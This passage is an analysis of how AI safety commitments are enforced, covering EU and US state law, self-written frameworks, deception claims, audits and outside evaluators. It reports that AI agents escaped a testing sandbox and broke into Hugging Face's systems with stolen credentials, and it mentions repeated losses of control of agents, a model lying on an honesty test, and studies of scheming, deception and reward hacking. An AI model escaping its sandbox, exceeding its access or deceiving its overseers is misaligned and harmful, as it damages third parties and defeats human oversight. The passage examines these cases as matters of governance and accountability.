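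3. Under Article 93(1), the Commission can require corrective measures, from reducing a serious risk that the evaluation found to recalling the model. A developer can try to head this off by offering binding commitments.
4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. The developer sees the preliminary findings and can answer them first, and the EU's courts can cancel or change the fine.

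The Commission can fine a developer before it reaches the end of the sequence. A developer that ignores a binding request, gives misleading answers or refuses access to its model risks the same maximum fine as one that breaks the safety rules. If the fine for withholding information were much lower, a developer with something to hide would do best to withhold it and pay the lower fine.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these developers, sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026, less than a month after it gained the power to make them. The legal news service Mondaq describes two sets. In one, the office asked companies about model security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named these companies, though Commissioner Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.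 The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks.

The training-data cases are more likely to produce an early fine. Anyone can check whether a company has published a summary, but the Commission would need inside evidence and technical judgement to prove that its safeguards were inadequate. A first fine for a missing summary would show that the Commission is willing to use its powers, but not that it can win a dispute over safety.

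Businesses that build products on a general-purpose model can also help the Commission find breaches, because they have a right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. They know the model well, although many would hesitate to accuse a supplier they depend on.

### American pressure on European fines

Most of the leading developers are American, and the Trump administration regards European fines on American technology companies as unfair. This could lower q, the chance that the Commission imposes a penalty after establishing a breach.

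The Commission's recent fines under other laws show some effect of American pressure. In September 2025 it fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business, after reports that the EU's trade commissioner had held up the decision for fear of American retaliation. President Trump responded by threatening a trade investigation. In December the Commission fined the social network X €120 million for breaking the EU's rules on online platforms. The US trade office then threatened to restrict European service companies, and the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed those rules, from entering the country.

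The Commission went ahead both times despite the threats, but they made every later decision harder. In the earlier example of a $900 million fine, if political pressure halved the chance of imposition, the developer's expected loss would fall from $270 million to $135 million, and a breach worth $200 million would become profitable. Even this smaller expected loss is 135 times the most that California could collect for a single violation.

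American pressure probably matters most for the harshest measures. An order withdrawing a leading American model from Europe might well start a trade dispute, while a fine of a few million euros for an unanswered letter probably would not. European businesses that use the model would also object to its withdrawal.

### Penalties for breaking self-written rules

The state laws penalise a developer for breaking a framework it wrote itself, so a developer can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

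Anthropic seems to have done this. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the new law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, which tracks AI companies' safety policies, describes the compliance document as much thinner than the policy. It defines levels of risk without binding the company to particular safeguards at each level. The detailed promises remained in the voluntary policy, and two months later Anthropic dropped the most important one, the promise to pause.

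OpenAI similarly has a Frontier Governance Framework that is narrower than its Preparedness Framework. The difference matters most for the promise to halt development at the Critical level. If only the narrower document counts as OpenAI's framework under the law, breaking a promise found only in the Preparedness Framework would not by itself bring a penalty.

This is a predictable response to the law, and it doesn't have to involve bad faith. A company's lawyers will advise against putting ambitious goals in a document if the company can be fined for missing them. But this leaves the public with precise promises that aren't binding, because the binding ones are kept vague.

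Even if a developer splits the documents, SB 53 can still apply to what it says about the voluntary one, because the law bans any misleading statement about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. If OpenAI announced that it had followed the Preparedness Framework when it knew it had not, the announcement could breach SB 53 even if the framework had no legal force. A developer faces less legal risk if it says nothing or openly changes the policy.

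#### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation since SB 53 took effect that a developer had broken its framework. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it classified as having High capability in cybersecurity. According to the Midas Project, that classification should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. OpenAI said early in its safety report that it was activating the associated safeguards, but acknowledged much later in the report that the measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

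OpenAI denied breaking the law. It replied that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require the misalignment safeguards only if a model could also work on its own over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, read the framework and found it unambiguous.

OpenAI's explanation may accurately describe what the company intended, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. If the safeguards depend on that capability, outsiders have little chance of showing when they became required.

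A California court could settle what the framework means, but only if the attorney general sued. A suit would be hard to justify for a $1 million penalty, since the state would need experts and internal documents. Judges are also usually reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear rule, which would benefit the company even though it wrote the rule.

#### Clear thresholds and changing rules

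More precise promises help, but a developer can still argue that a promise doesn't apply. In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher objects that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it can act on its own, as coding models often do. Because the threshold and the score were both public, the dispute was only about whether coding models were exempt.

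The state laws also let developers weaken their frameworks. A developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. As SB 53 is worded, a developer could change a rule on 1 March, release a model under the new rule on 10 March, and tell the public on 30 March. Having to explain the change may embarrass a company that weakens its safeguards for commercial reasons, but no official has to approve the explanation.

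A legal penalty can also distort how a company interprets the tests that trigger a safeguard. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. A small fine adds little to that pressure, since most of it comes from the cost of delaying a model. But a fine large enough to deter a breach would also give the company a stronger reason to interpret an ambiguous result in its favour.

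Gallagher wants someone other than AI developers to write the rules they are audited against, much as in American accounting. There, a private board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board, so companies don't choose the rules that their auditors apply. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has advised the White House, thinks SB 53's flexibility may be a strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know which safeguards are best.

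Ball's point about legislators is reasonable, but a law can require a result without choosing the method. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, regardless of what they have written in their own frameworks. The Commission can therefore object that a framework is too weak, while an American attorney general enforcing SB 53 is mostly limited to checking whether the company followed it. The EU approach creates uncertainty for European developers, who can follow their own rules faithfully and still be in breach.

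### When a voluntary promise becomes a deceptive statement

A voluntary promise can become enforceable when a company uses it to attract customers or investors. The company commits an offence if it misleads people about whether it is keeping the promise, even though the promise is not a contract with the public.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to prove that a company's claim or omission was likely to mislead reasonable consumers and affect their decisions, but not that the company meant to deceive anyone. It usually presumes that an explicit claim is likely to affect consumers' decisions.

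Vague claims such as "we take safety seriously" are hard to prosecute because they could describe almost any company. A specific claim such as "we test every model for dangerous hacking skills before release" is easier because it is either true or false. Promises about the future are harder to prosecute than specific claims about current practice, because a company may sincerely change its mind. The FTC would need to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, or went on advertising it after abandoning it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment would be difficult to attack because the company announced the change.

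The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception. Instead, it obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, and can seek penalties if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over misleading privacy promises and paid no fine. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. An AI developer under a similar order could face a far larger penalty than any in the state AI laws, but it would come under such an order only after deceiving the public.

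The FTC's current leaders seem unlikely to bring such a case. In 2025 the White House told the agency to review past orders that burden AI innovation, and that December the agency cancelled an order against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

State attorneys general can use similar laws without waiting for the FTC. Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June 2026 over ChatGPT's dangers to its users. The Florida Attorney General relied partly on the state's law against deceptive and unfair trade practices. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the state sought up to $10,000 per violation. Eight more states filed suits in October.

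#### Promises to investors

Securities law covers false statements to people who buy a company's shares, including shares in a private company. Investors who sue for fraud generally have to prove that a statement was false and important, that the company knew it was false or was reckless about whether it was true, that they relied on it, and that they lost money as a result when the truth emerged. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share sales, does not have to prove that investors relied on the statement or lost money.

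The rules are stricter when a company first sells shares to the public, because buyers can sue over an important false statement in the offering document without proving that the company meant to mislead them. OpenAI reportedly plans to go public. If it does, claiming in that document that it follows its Preparedness Framework would carry much more legal risk than making the same claim on its website.

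A company's safety statements can lead to a securities case, as Boeing's did. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing assured the public that the plane was as safe as any that had ever flown, although it already knew that the MCAS software needed fixing. In 2022 it paid $200 million to settle the SEC's charges that it had misled investors, without admitting or denying the findings.

Securities law protects investors, though, and they may profit when a developer breaks a safety promise. If a developer secretly skips a month of testing and releases its model early, its shares may rise. Shareholders have a reason to sue only if the secret comes out and the price falls, so they are unlikely to sue over a lapse that endangers outsiders but doesn't affect the share price.

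### The Hugging Face break-in

The most serious enforcement case against an AI developer began in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out attacks and had confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software packages.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* relays OpenAI's account of what happened next. The models found an unknown flaw in the package service and used it to move through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. OpenAI initially said the models had reasoned that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face's systems with stolen credentials and another unknown flaw. Hugging Face detected and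 stopped the attack on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its testing. Outside investigators later examined the agents' behaviour.

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the incident to the state. A critical safety incident normally involves death, injury or catastrophic harm, and none occurred here. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. KQED treats the break-in as excluded because it happened during a safety evaluation. But the exclusion may not apply, because OpenAI designed the test to elicit hacking, not deception of OpenAI itself. New York and Illinois use the same definition, so the same uncertainty would arise under their laws.

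State officials could investigate without that duty. A group of attorneys general, including the Iowa Attorney General (2026), wrote to OpenAI on 4 August about the escape. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. California issued its own subpoena in the autumn and, on 16 November, filed the first lawsuit by a state over the attacks.

### California's case against OpenAI

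Attorney General Rob Bonta's suit has two claims, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). The first uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight while missing or ignoring signs that agents were escaping.

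In its deception claim, California uses OpenAI's voluntary assurances as evidence against the company. The state will have to identify what OpenAI told the public and show that those statements were likely to mislead people, given what was happening inside the company, but it doesn't have to show that OpenAI broke its safety framework.

The other claim is public nuisance, the law against conduct that unreasonably harms or endangers a whole community. It traditionally dealt with hazards such as polluted water and blocked roads, but California courts have also applied it to companies that promoted lead paint. Bonta argues that the danger to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value in unsafe testing. OpenAI could reply that the actual damage was limited, and that responsible developers test a model's hacking skills to find out whether it is dangerous.

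Nobody at OpenAI told the models to attack Hugging Face, so the state also has to connect the company's choices to what the agents did. In the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta's office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. According to the complaint, OpenAI had also reported losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A pattern of earlier escapes would make the attack easier to foresee, but incidents that happened or came to light after July would not show what OpenAI should have expected beforehand.

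The penalty could be small or very large, depending on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI organisations it has sued. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each organisation, the total would be $400,000. If it counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at only $1,250 per violation.

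The court orders Bonta wants may matter more than the penalty. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the suit would force OpenAI to use monitoring systems and secure testing environments. A judge could punish OpenAI for disobeying such an order, so a win for the state would create a conditional sanction with precise terms that OpenAI did not write. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, although profits from careless testing would be hard to calculate.

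OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misbehaviour by its agents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that OpenAI had promised in September to disclose such incidents even when their significance was uncertain.

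Other labs having the same problem is at most a partial defence for OpenAI. It could help if OpenAI's precautions matched those of careful competitors, but it could also hurt, because a well-known danger is easier to foresee. The later improvements are better evidence that OpenAI is taking the problem seriously now than that its testing was safe in July. No court has yet ruled on these questions.

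### New enforcers and federal proposals

On 17 November 2026, ahead of the RAISE Act's effective date, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced a specialist unit to lead enforcement of the Act and give technical help to other investigations. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) notes that her office has also encouraged employees of AI companies to report wrongdoing. Technical staff and inside sources should raise the chance of detecting a breach, which is especially important because the maximum penalty is low. The Act also makes large developers pay for the state office that will receive their incident reports, so it won't have to compete with schools and hospitals for money.

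Three major bills in Congress would go further than the state laws by letting the federal government block dangerous models. None had become law by early December 2026. *The Frontier Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced by Lori Trahan, would license outside organisations to assess whether the largest developers' frameworks and safeguards are adequate. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm others, which is close to what California is trying to establish in court. Officials might rarely dare to block a model already in wide use. Schiff's bill avoids much of that difficulty because nobody would yet depend on the model, and the developer would lose sales until it satisfied the regulator.

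## Outside audits of AI developers compared

The licensed assessors proposed in Trahan's bill do not exist yet. In late 2026, outsiders who examine a frontier developer negotiate the terms with the company, and those terms vary widely. METR assesses both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it can see most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, while its first assessment under OpenAI's new programme covers a single training run.

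### What an audit examines

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of what an audit should cover. Its proposed audits would examine four kinds of risk: misuse of a model, for instance for cyberattacks; model behavior the developer did not intend; theft of the model or its users' data; and social harms such as addiction. For each risk, the auditor checks whether the company's claims are true and also judges its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice, so an auditor might confirm that a monitoring system works as the company described and still find it inadequate.

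The audit should cover the whole company because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Brundage and colleagues give four ways this happens:

- The auditor examines the company's best-behaved product while a riskier research model runs inside the building.
- The company changes a setting after the audit, for example by giving the model a new tool or relaxing a filter.
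- Safe parts add up to an unsafe system. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software strings many of its small tasks together.
- The company protects its public service well but stores the model's weights carelessly.

The Hugging Face break-in shows the danger of auditing only products. It began in an internal test, so even a perfect audit of ChatGPT would have missed it.

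Auditors need to look at a company's computers and its decision-making as well as its models. They can find undisclosed training runs in records of computing use, and learn from interviews that staff routinely skip a step the written policy requires.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they support, on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Accountants make a similar distinction between "limited" and "reasonable" assurance.

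| Level | Typical length | Main access | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Several versions of one model, some company documents, a few interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Undisclosed models; staff not following the written policy; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, samples of training logs, computing and incident records, staff from several departments | Carelessness; selective reporting of good test results; departures from policy in the areas examined | Problems outside the sample; sustained concealment |
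| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Sophisticated tampering with the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

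If a developer announced that it had paused training a dangerous model for two weeks, an AAL-1 auditor would mostly have to accept the company's written statement. An AAL-2 auditor could compare the statement with records of how the company used its computers and ask engineers what they were doing, but would have to assume that the records were complete. An AAL-3 auditor would have a running account of all the company's computing, so a large secret run would leave a gap in the figures. Someone who suspected the company of falsifying that account would want AAL-4, where the hardware helps confirm how it has been used.

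The step from AAL-1 to AAL-2 is the important one for enforcing commitments. An AAL-1 audit can establish that a company has a rule against releasing a model before certain tests, but confirming that the company followed the rule for a particular release requires an AAL-2 audit.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, though they thought AAL-3 might be ready by early 2027 if serious investment began soon. They estimate, with high uncertainty, that an audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 at AAL-1, $1 million or more at AAL-2, and several million dollars a year at the two highest levels. Even the highest figure would be negligible for a company with Anthropic's revenue, so a leading developer would mainly be giving up secrecy in a deep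 audit.

The paper's many co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of work and stand to gain from more demand for it. But the paper rates the best practice of the time at only AAL-1 on its scale, and concedes that other professions might not call an engagement at that level an audit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four "layers of controls and audits". Each company will monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack into other systems. An internal team will check that this monitoring works. An outside "auditor or evaluator" will check the monitoring independently.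 An independent committee of the board will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

A company could keep the outside-audit promise with little effort. The wording allows an evaluator in place of an auditor, so a few weeks of tests on one model might be enough. As National Law Review points out, the accord doesn't define independence, prescribe a method or require anyone to publish the results. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the companies will meet regularly to work out standards, so they will help decide what counts as passing their own audits.

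The test is also weak because the auditor assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", and the developer decides what is intended. If a developer intends its monitoring system to review a tenth of its AI agents' actions, an auditor who finds that it does so can report success.

The accord has no penalty for violations and no agency to supervise it, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that ignored it would face only embarrassment, but one that falsely advertised that it had passed an audit could face a claim for deception.

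OpenAI has cited the accord as a reason for its new assessments, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But the accord probably changed little at OpenAI or Anthropic, because the chief executives of both had already promised that September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. The signatories also accepted that turning these steps into law may make sense. That could matter more than the promises, since they will find it awkward to argue later that an audit requirement is unworkable.

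### Anthropic's outside reviewers

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provided for outside review well before the accord. Version 2, adopted in October 2024, committed the company to seek outside experts' views on its assessments of capabilities and safeguards. It also committed the company to have an outsider check, about once a year, whether it had followed the policy's main procedures. This check was narrow, since a company can follow every procedure and still make a bad decision.

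Under the version 3 series, in force since February 2026, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports that explain the dangers of its models and why it considers them acceptable. In certain circumstances it must appoint outside experts without major conflicts of interest, give them the report with few or no redactions, and let them criticise its reasoning in public. When version 3.0 came out, none of Anthropic's models required such a review, so the company started with voluntary trials.

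METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an early outside audit, reviews the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report about AI speeding up AI research. METR's evidence included five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. Because Anthropic supplied all of this material, METR could check the company's argument for consistency but had less chance of finding something the company had overlooked.

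#### Three tiers of access

In October 2026 Anthropic gave a METR team access similar to an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can read the sensitive evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of outside evaluators. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact their reports, but the evaluators can publicly dispute the redactions. Those in the top tier have similar publication rights and employee-like access.

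METR is the only organisation in the top tier so far. Six of its staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings and can redact only narrow categories of information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company has encouraged its employees to talk to the METR team as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

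SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's permission to publish its findings. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. If the review is harsh, Anthropic might therefore refuse to move SecureBio to a higher tier or to let it publish, and SecureBio could feel this pressure even if Anthropic doesn't intend it.

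Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station permanently in large banks. The comparison is fair about access, but bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change its practices, and the bank can't remove them. METR can't give Anthropic such orders, and it works there at Anthropic's invitation.

METR's arrangement seems to fall between AAL-2 and AAL-3 on the scale of assurance levels. Its access is broader than a typical AAL-2 audit needs, but an AAL-3 auditor could examine any system, including the architecture. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the developer to pay. METR may meet that condition, since it has traditionally refused payment from developers for its assessments. It can afford to refuse because it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

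### OpenAI's four assessors

Before 2026, OpenAI mainly used outsiders to test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, several groups tested abilities such as hacking, deceiving and working independently for long periods. These tests evaluated the model and revealed little about how the company behaved.

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four organisations would work inside the company.

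**Apollo Research** studies whether AI models scheme against their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for attempts by OpenAI's models to subvert the controls on them. The team will test four claims: that training has not rewarded subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it while working inside OpenAI, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. This resembles an audit more than ordinary testing does, because Apollo starts from a definite statement about the models and looks for evidence against it. Apollo will publish two reports.

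**Transluce**, a nonprofit research lab, will examine the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is scored). According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will have six weeks of access, starting in early December, to a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts from earlier training and test runs.

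**METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR can set its own priorities within that run. OpenAI acknowledges that this assessment is narrower than what METR has proposed for such assessments. The two have also agreed in principle on a broader study of OpenAI's monitoring systems, but not on its scope.

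**Goodfire**, a company that analyses the inner workings of AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training runs. It will publish some findings, but OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make the models safer, but a consultant who helps fix a system is in a poor position to audit it.

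#### How much access counts as employee-like

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another AI safety research group, who objects that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list approaches Apollo, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

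OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. Its agreement with Transluce already includes plans for a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) also objects that OpenAI can approve the people on many of the teams. This complaint is less serious because any company would screen strangers before showing them its most valuable secrets. In Transluce's case, the screening covers security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The list of approved employees is harder to defend because the person who knows about a problem may not be on it.

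Apollo also can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Some rule like this is sensible, since employees can be wrong about what happened in another department. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo can tell the public and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it can't ask for something to be removed merely because a finding is unfavourable.

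A larger gap for enforcing OpenAI's commitments is that, as Mowshowitz notes, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. All of them concern how models behave or whether OpenAI's tests and monitoring would detect that behavior. Nobody has the job of checking, for example, whether OpenAI halted the work on Astra that its Preparedness Framework required it to halt. Transluce's planned second assessment would come closest, because it would examine how test results affect the decision to release a model.

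### The terms side by side

Where a document leaves a point open, the table marks it as unspecified.

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Standard | Access | Who may publish | Who gets the full report | What must follow a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The developer chooses; payment unspecified | The company's controls work as the company intended | Unspecified | Unspecified | An independent committee of the board | The committee must ensure a fix; no penalty |
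| Anthropic's risk report reviews | Anthropic chooses | Whether the report's reasoning is sound | The report, with few or no redactions | The reviewer | Anthropic and the reviewer | No penalty |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic chooses; METR has relied on donors | METR's own judgement of risks, incidents and practices | Close to an employee's | METR, after narrow redactions | Anthropic and METR | No penalty |
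| Anthropic and SecureBio | Anthropic chooses | The soundness of one chapter of a risk report | Limited | SecureBio, with Anthropic's approval | Anthropic and SecureBio | No penalty |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | OpenAI chooses | Four claims about models subverting controls | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Apollo, after redactions | OpenAI and Apollo | No penalty |
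| OpenAI and Transluce | OpenAI chooses; it pays for computing but not for the work | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests | A handful of models, selected tests, transcripts | Transluce, after redactions and only about released models | The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | No penalty |

The developer chooses the assessor in every arrangement in the table. Some proposals would have someone else assign auditors, but none of these arrangements adopts one. Disagreements over redactions have also arisen.

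The arrangements differ most in who learns about a problem. Suppose METR, working at Anthropic, and Transluce, working at OpenAI, each find that an unreleased model regularly deceives the people testing it. METR could tell the public, unless the finding fell within one of the narrow categories that Anthropic can redact. Transluce's agreement bars it from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so it would instead give the complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which can stop OpenAI from releasing a model. METR's warning would reach more people, but none of them could compel Anthropic to respond.

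If Transluce and OpenAI disagree over access or redactions, Transluce can take the matter to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee, or to the committee directly. Transluce will also publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can at least give the results less weight where access was refused.

### Audits in state law

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring audits. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act will require large frontier developers to get an outside audit every year.

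The maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation makes a cheap audit much more likely than a thorough one. A missed audit is easy to detect, so assume the state always notices and collects the maximum once a year. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, a developer that cared only about money would then buy an AAL-1 audit for $300,000 to $600,000 to avoid the fine. It might not buy an AAL-2 audit, which costs at least as much as the first fine, and it would have little reason to volunteer for continuous oversight at several million dollars a year. Which audit developers choose will depend heavily on how strictly the state interprets the word "audit".

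An Illinois audit could also help the state enforce the rest of the Act. If an auditor found that a developer had ignored its own safety framework, the attorney general could investigate that as a separate violation. But developers would still write their own frameworks, and an auditor will rarely find a clear breach of a vague one.

The 2025 version of California's SB 813, a bill by Senator Jerry McNerney, would have rewarded AI developers for passing an audit. It would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to set safety standards and certify developers that met them. Certification would have been voluntary, but a developer whose model was certified at the time of an injury would have had a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage.

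A certificate that helps a developer in court could be worth far more than the audit costs. If a developer sees a 10% chance of paying $500 million after an accident, its expected loss is $50 million. A certificate that halved its chance of losing in court would be worth $25 million. Companies would have a strong reason to seek audits without any threat from the state, and a certifier with high standards could require them to improve their safeguards in return.

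The same $25 million would also tempt a developer to look for the most lenient certifier. The protection would make it harder for injured people to win compensation, even if the certifier had made a mistake. Liability is itself a conditional sanction, imposed only if a company's carelessness harms someone, so a bad certificate would weaken the sanction in the cases where the audit had failed. The protection is therefore worth offering only if the state can identify and remove poor certifiers.

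AB 1405, a separate California bill by Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would in its 2025 form have required anyone conducting AI audits under state law to register with a state agency first, and given the public a way to report misconduct by auditors. It offered developers no protection against lawsuits. Combined with SB 813, it would have partly addressed the problem of lenient certifiers, although a register mostly helps after an auditor has a bad reputation.

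### Whether directors have to act on an audit

One argument for audits without penalties is that they work through the company's directors. Once an auditor has warned the board in writing about a serious danger, the directors can no longer say they didn't know, and directors who knowingly ignore such warnings face legal penalties. If that is right, a voluntary promise like the accord's, under which audit reports go to a board committee, has more force than it seems to.

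The law supports part of this. OpenAI Group and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Since the *Caremark* decision of 1996, Delaware's courts have expected directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system for learning about serious problems and to respond to the warnings it produces. In 2019 the state's supreme court let shareholders of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sue its directors after contaminated ice cream killed three people. The board had no regular way to hear about food safety, although safe food was essential to the business.

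Boeing's directors faced a similar suit over the 737 MAX. In 2021 a Delaware judge allowed it to proceed, partly because the board had no committee responsible for airplane safety and had treated the first crash mainly as a public relations problem. The directors settled for $237.5 million. An AI developer's board that never asked about dangerous models could expect the same criticism, so directors have a reason to commission audits and read them.

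But the duty is much weaker than a duty to fix whatever the auditor finds. Shareholders have to prove that the directors acted in bad faith, and a slow or mistaken response is not enough. Suppose an auditor tells a board that the company's monitoring misses a third of what its AI agents do. The directors discuss the finding, order a six-month review and let the next model go ahead in the meantime. The decision might be terrible, but the directors would probably have met their legal duty because they considered the warning and acted on it.

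Delaware's courts are also more willing to blame directors for ignoring signs of illegality than for taking a business risk that turned out badly. An auditor's finding therefore carries more legal weight if the conduct it describes is against the law. Since California's SB 53 took effect in 2026, a report that a developer departed from its safety framework may describe a violation of law rather than just a broken promise, which puts directors who do nothing in a much worse legal position. The small fines in the state laws could therefore make audit findings harder for directors to ignore, even if they deter very little directly.

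This kind of suit may also fail to protect the public, because the right to sue belongs to the company's shareholders and any money normally goes to the company. Boeing's insurers paid its settlement to Boeing rather than to the families of the dead. If a developer ignores an audit and endangers the public but makes a profit, its shareholders have no reason to sue.

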